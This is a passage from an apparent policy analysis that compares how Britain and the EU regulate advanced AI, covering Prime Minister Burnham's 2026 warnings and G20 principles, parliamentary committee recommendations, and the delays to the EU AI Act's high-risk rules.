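On 30 November Burnham gave evidence to the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons committees. He quoted a letter from the AI Security Institute about companies using AI to build their next models (transcript in *Evidence from the Prime Minister*, Liaison Committee, 2026). The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it.

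Burnham proposed four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and AI for the public good. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will adopt them in a "Manchester Compact" at its November 2027 summit. The Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), also announced a cabinet committee on AI, but no AI bill. When MPs asked about a bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

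Ministers' language has changed far more than the rules.

| When | The government's message | What changed in the oversight of advanced AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Regulation should favour innovation | Principles for existing regulators |
| Autumn 2023 | People could lose control of AI | A testing institute without legal powers |
| July 2024 | The most powerful models need binding rules | Nothing |
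| February 2025 | Security risks come first | The institute's name and focus |
| January to June 2026 | Britain is in a race | Nothing |
| November 2026 | AI is near a tipping point | A cabinet committee, and more money for testing |

Burnham was unusually open about who had influenced him. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), Burnham says his intervention came from conversations with AI companies, the AI Security Institute and other leaders. He adds that even some people in the companies now think governments need to intervene. As in May 2023, a prime minister adopted the language of caution after talking to the companies.

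He did not mention ControlAI, but this is only weak evidence against its influence. A prime minister has good reason to credit experts and chief executives before a campaign group, and some of the people he consulted may have heard the argument from campaigners.

The institute's letter explains Burnham's wording better than his priorities, because it arrived the day before the hearing and he had already promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda. A cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions three days before the hearing probably added urgency, but Burnham's principles deal mostly with oversight of developers, which has little to do with defending a department's computers.

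The institute's role fits Baumgartner and colleagues' argument that institutions created during a surge of attention tend to outlast it. Sunak founded it amid the alarm of 2023. Three years later Burnham, a prime minister from another party, drew much of his case from it and credited Sunak for founding it.

Burnham also took up only part of what MPs had recommended. His questioner, Byrne, said the principles echoed his committee's report from two weeks earlier, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), which identified ten gaps in British oversight of AI. Burnham and the committee both wanted independent checks and incident reporting, but the committee wanted the reporting to be mandatory. It also called for legal powers to inspect models and halt their deployment, redress for injured people, and protection for whistleblowers, none of which Burnham's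 principles included.

Safety researchers had good access to that committee. According to the committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), its first witnesses in October were Daniel Kokotajlo of *AI 2027* and three other AI specialists. Policy executives from four AI companies appeared next, followed by officials. One of the executives, Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic, had been Sunak's chief of staff when Britain hosted the Bletchley summit.

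Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights was more receptive to critics who focus on AI's present harms. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the committee made 20 recommendations in September, including a ban on AI that infers people's emotions and duties on developers as well as on the organisations that use their systems. The government, which has to answer a formal inquiry but doesn't have to legislate, emphasised existing regulators in its reply on 20 November.

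Burnham told MPs it was "unbelievable" how quickly the salience of AI had grown since July, as The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If Culpepper is right about salience, companies should now find it harder to prevent binding rules. A G20 agreement would still need the cooperation of President Trump, who in September dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If British legislation has to wait for that agreement, Trump could delay the legislation by refusing to cooperate.

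### Competitiveness and the EU's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before most politicians had heard of large language models. The proposal concentrated on uses of AI in areas such as hiring and policing and had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added such rules during the negotiations, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace them with self-regulation. The three governments wanted to protect European start-ups, including France's Mistral.

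The final law kept the rules and gave the developers of the most capable models extra duties to assess dangers and report serious incidents. Shortly before Parliament's final vote in March 2024, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some legislators felt misled, because the argument for sparing Mistral had been that Europe needed a rival to American companies.

The competitiveness argument gained support after the law was in force. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the Commission that regulation was holding back European technology companies. In February 2025, the day Vance spoke in Paris, the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed AI liability directive. In July more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause in the Act's main duties. A Commission spokesman ruled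 out a pause, but in November the Commission proposed delaying some of those duties.

A month before that proposal, the policy analyst Lam Tran argued in *The Age of AI Anxiety* (2025) that lobbying by big technology companies, resistance from member states and American trade pressure had already turned the Act into a "diluted compromise". All three pressures came before the delay, so the dates don't show which mattered most. The deal that negotiators for Parliament and the member states reached in May 2026 is more informative.

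| Rules | Original start | Start after the May 2026 deal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products, such as toys and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The rules on general-purpose models kept their original dates, even though they fall mainly on American companies. This suggests that American pressure was not the main cause of the delay to other rules. The companies that signed the July letter also got less than they asked for, which was a delay of 24 months and a pause in the rules on general-purpose models too.

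The Commission's explanation fits the dates better. Companies were supposed to meet the high-risk rules by following technical standards, and the organisations writing those standards were late. But late standards don't explain the whole proposal. The Commission also wanted to stop requiring developers to register certain systems that they had judged not to be high-risk. That change had nothing to do with standards and was more likely meant to reduce burdens on business. The negotiators restored the registration duty in the May deal.

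More than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions opposed the Commission's wider package, which also loosened privacy rules. They called it the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They objected that the delay would leave people without protection in areas such as hiring and policing, and that the Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment.

Their case is strengthened because the delay could affect people for much longer than 16 months. The Act's high-risk rules generally don't cover privately used systems that were on the market before the rules began, unless the design later changes significantly. A company could start selling hiring software in November 2027, leave it largely unaltered and avoid the duties for years. A job applicant whom that software rejected in 2029 would still be affected by the delay.

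Critics focused on AI's present harms also gained from the deal. After a scandal in early 2026 over sexual images that Elon Musk's chatbot Grok made of people without their consent, the negotiators added a ban on AI systems that make such images. Britain and the United States had already passed laws against these images, whose victims are easy to identify.

### Why the outcomes differ

Each narrative has reached a different level of influence in Britain and the EU.

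| | Britain | European Union |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caution | Position: prime ministers warn of losing control | Decision: legal duties for the most capable models |
| Acceleration | Decision by default: no binding rules for advanced models | Decision: a delay to the high-risk rules |
| Present harms | Mostly position: committees call for new rights and duties | Decision: rules on high-risk uses, though delayed |

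Existing law explains much of this difference. British ministers who want binding rules have to find parliamentary time, win votes and accept any dispute with Washington, while their opponents need only a delay. In the EU, opponents had to get both the European Parliament and the member states to approve new dates before the original ones arrived. Once advocates of caution have won a law, the need for that approval helps them even if legislators later turn to other issues.

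Party control matters less in Britain than the views of the prime minister and a few colleagues. A Conservative founded the safety institute, Labour ministers renamed it and talked of a race, and another Labour prime minister then warned of a tipping point. A campaigner or chief executive who convinces the prime minister can therefore change the government's position quickly, but the next prime minister can reverse it. No single leader has that power in the EU. The 2024 European elections strengthened the right in Parliament, which made it easier to find a majority for lighter rules.

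Formal consultation gives outsiders access in both Britain and the EU, but it has led to binding text more often in the EU. Academics and civil-society groups there can comment on a draft law or code that will take effect, and companies have to state publicly which duties they want to weaken. In Britain, committees can question executives and demand a reply from ministers, but without a government bill, their witnesses have no draft law to suggest changes to.

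Chatham House, a London think tank, names four factors that determine whether a crisis leads to effective governance: how people frame the incident, who has legitimate authority, whether established ways to coordinate exist, and whether the main actors' incentives align. Burnham has the framing, and his majority in the Commons gives him the authority. But his plan depends on coordination and aligned incentives, the two factors he controls least. G20 governments have no established way to enforce AI rules, and the American government sees AI as a race to win. A British law would apply to fewer developers than a global agreement, but Parliament could pass it without American or Chinese consent.
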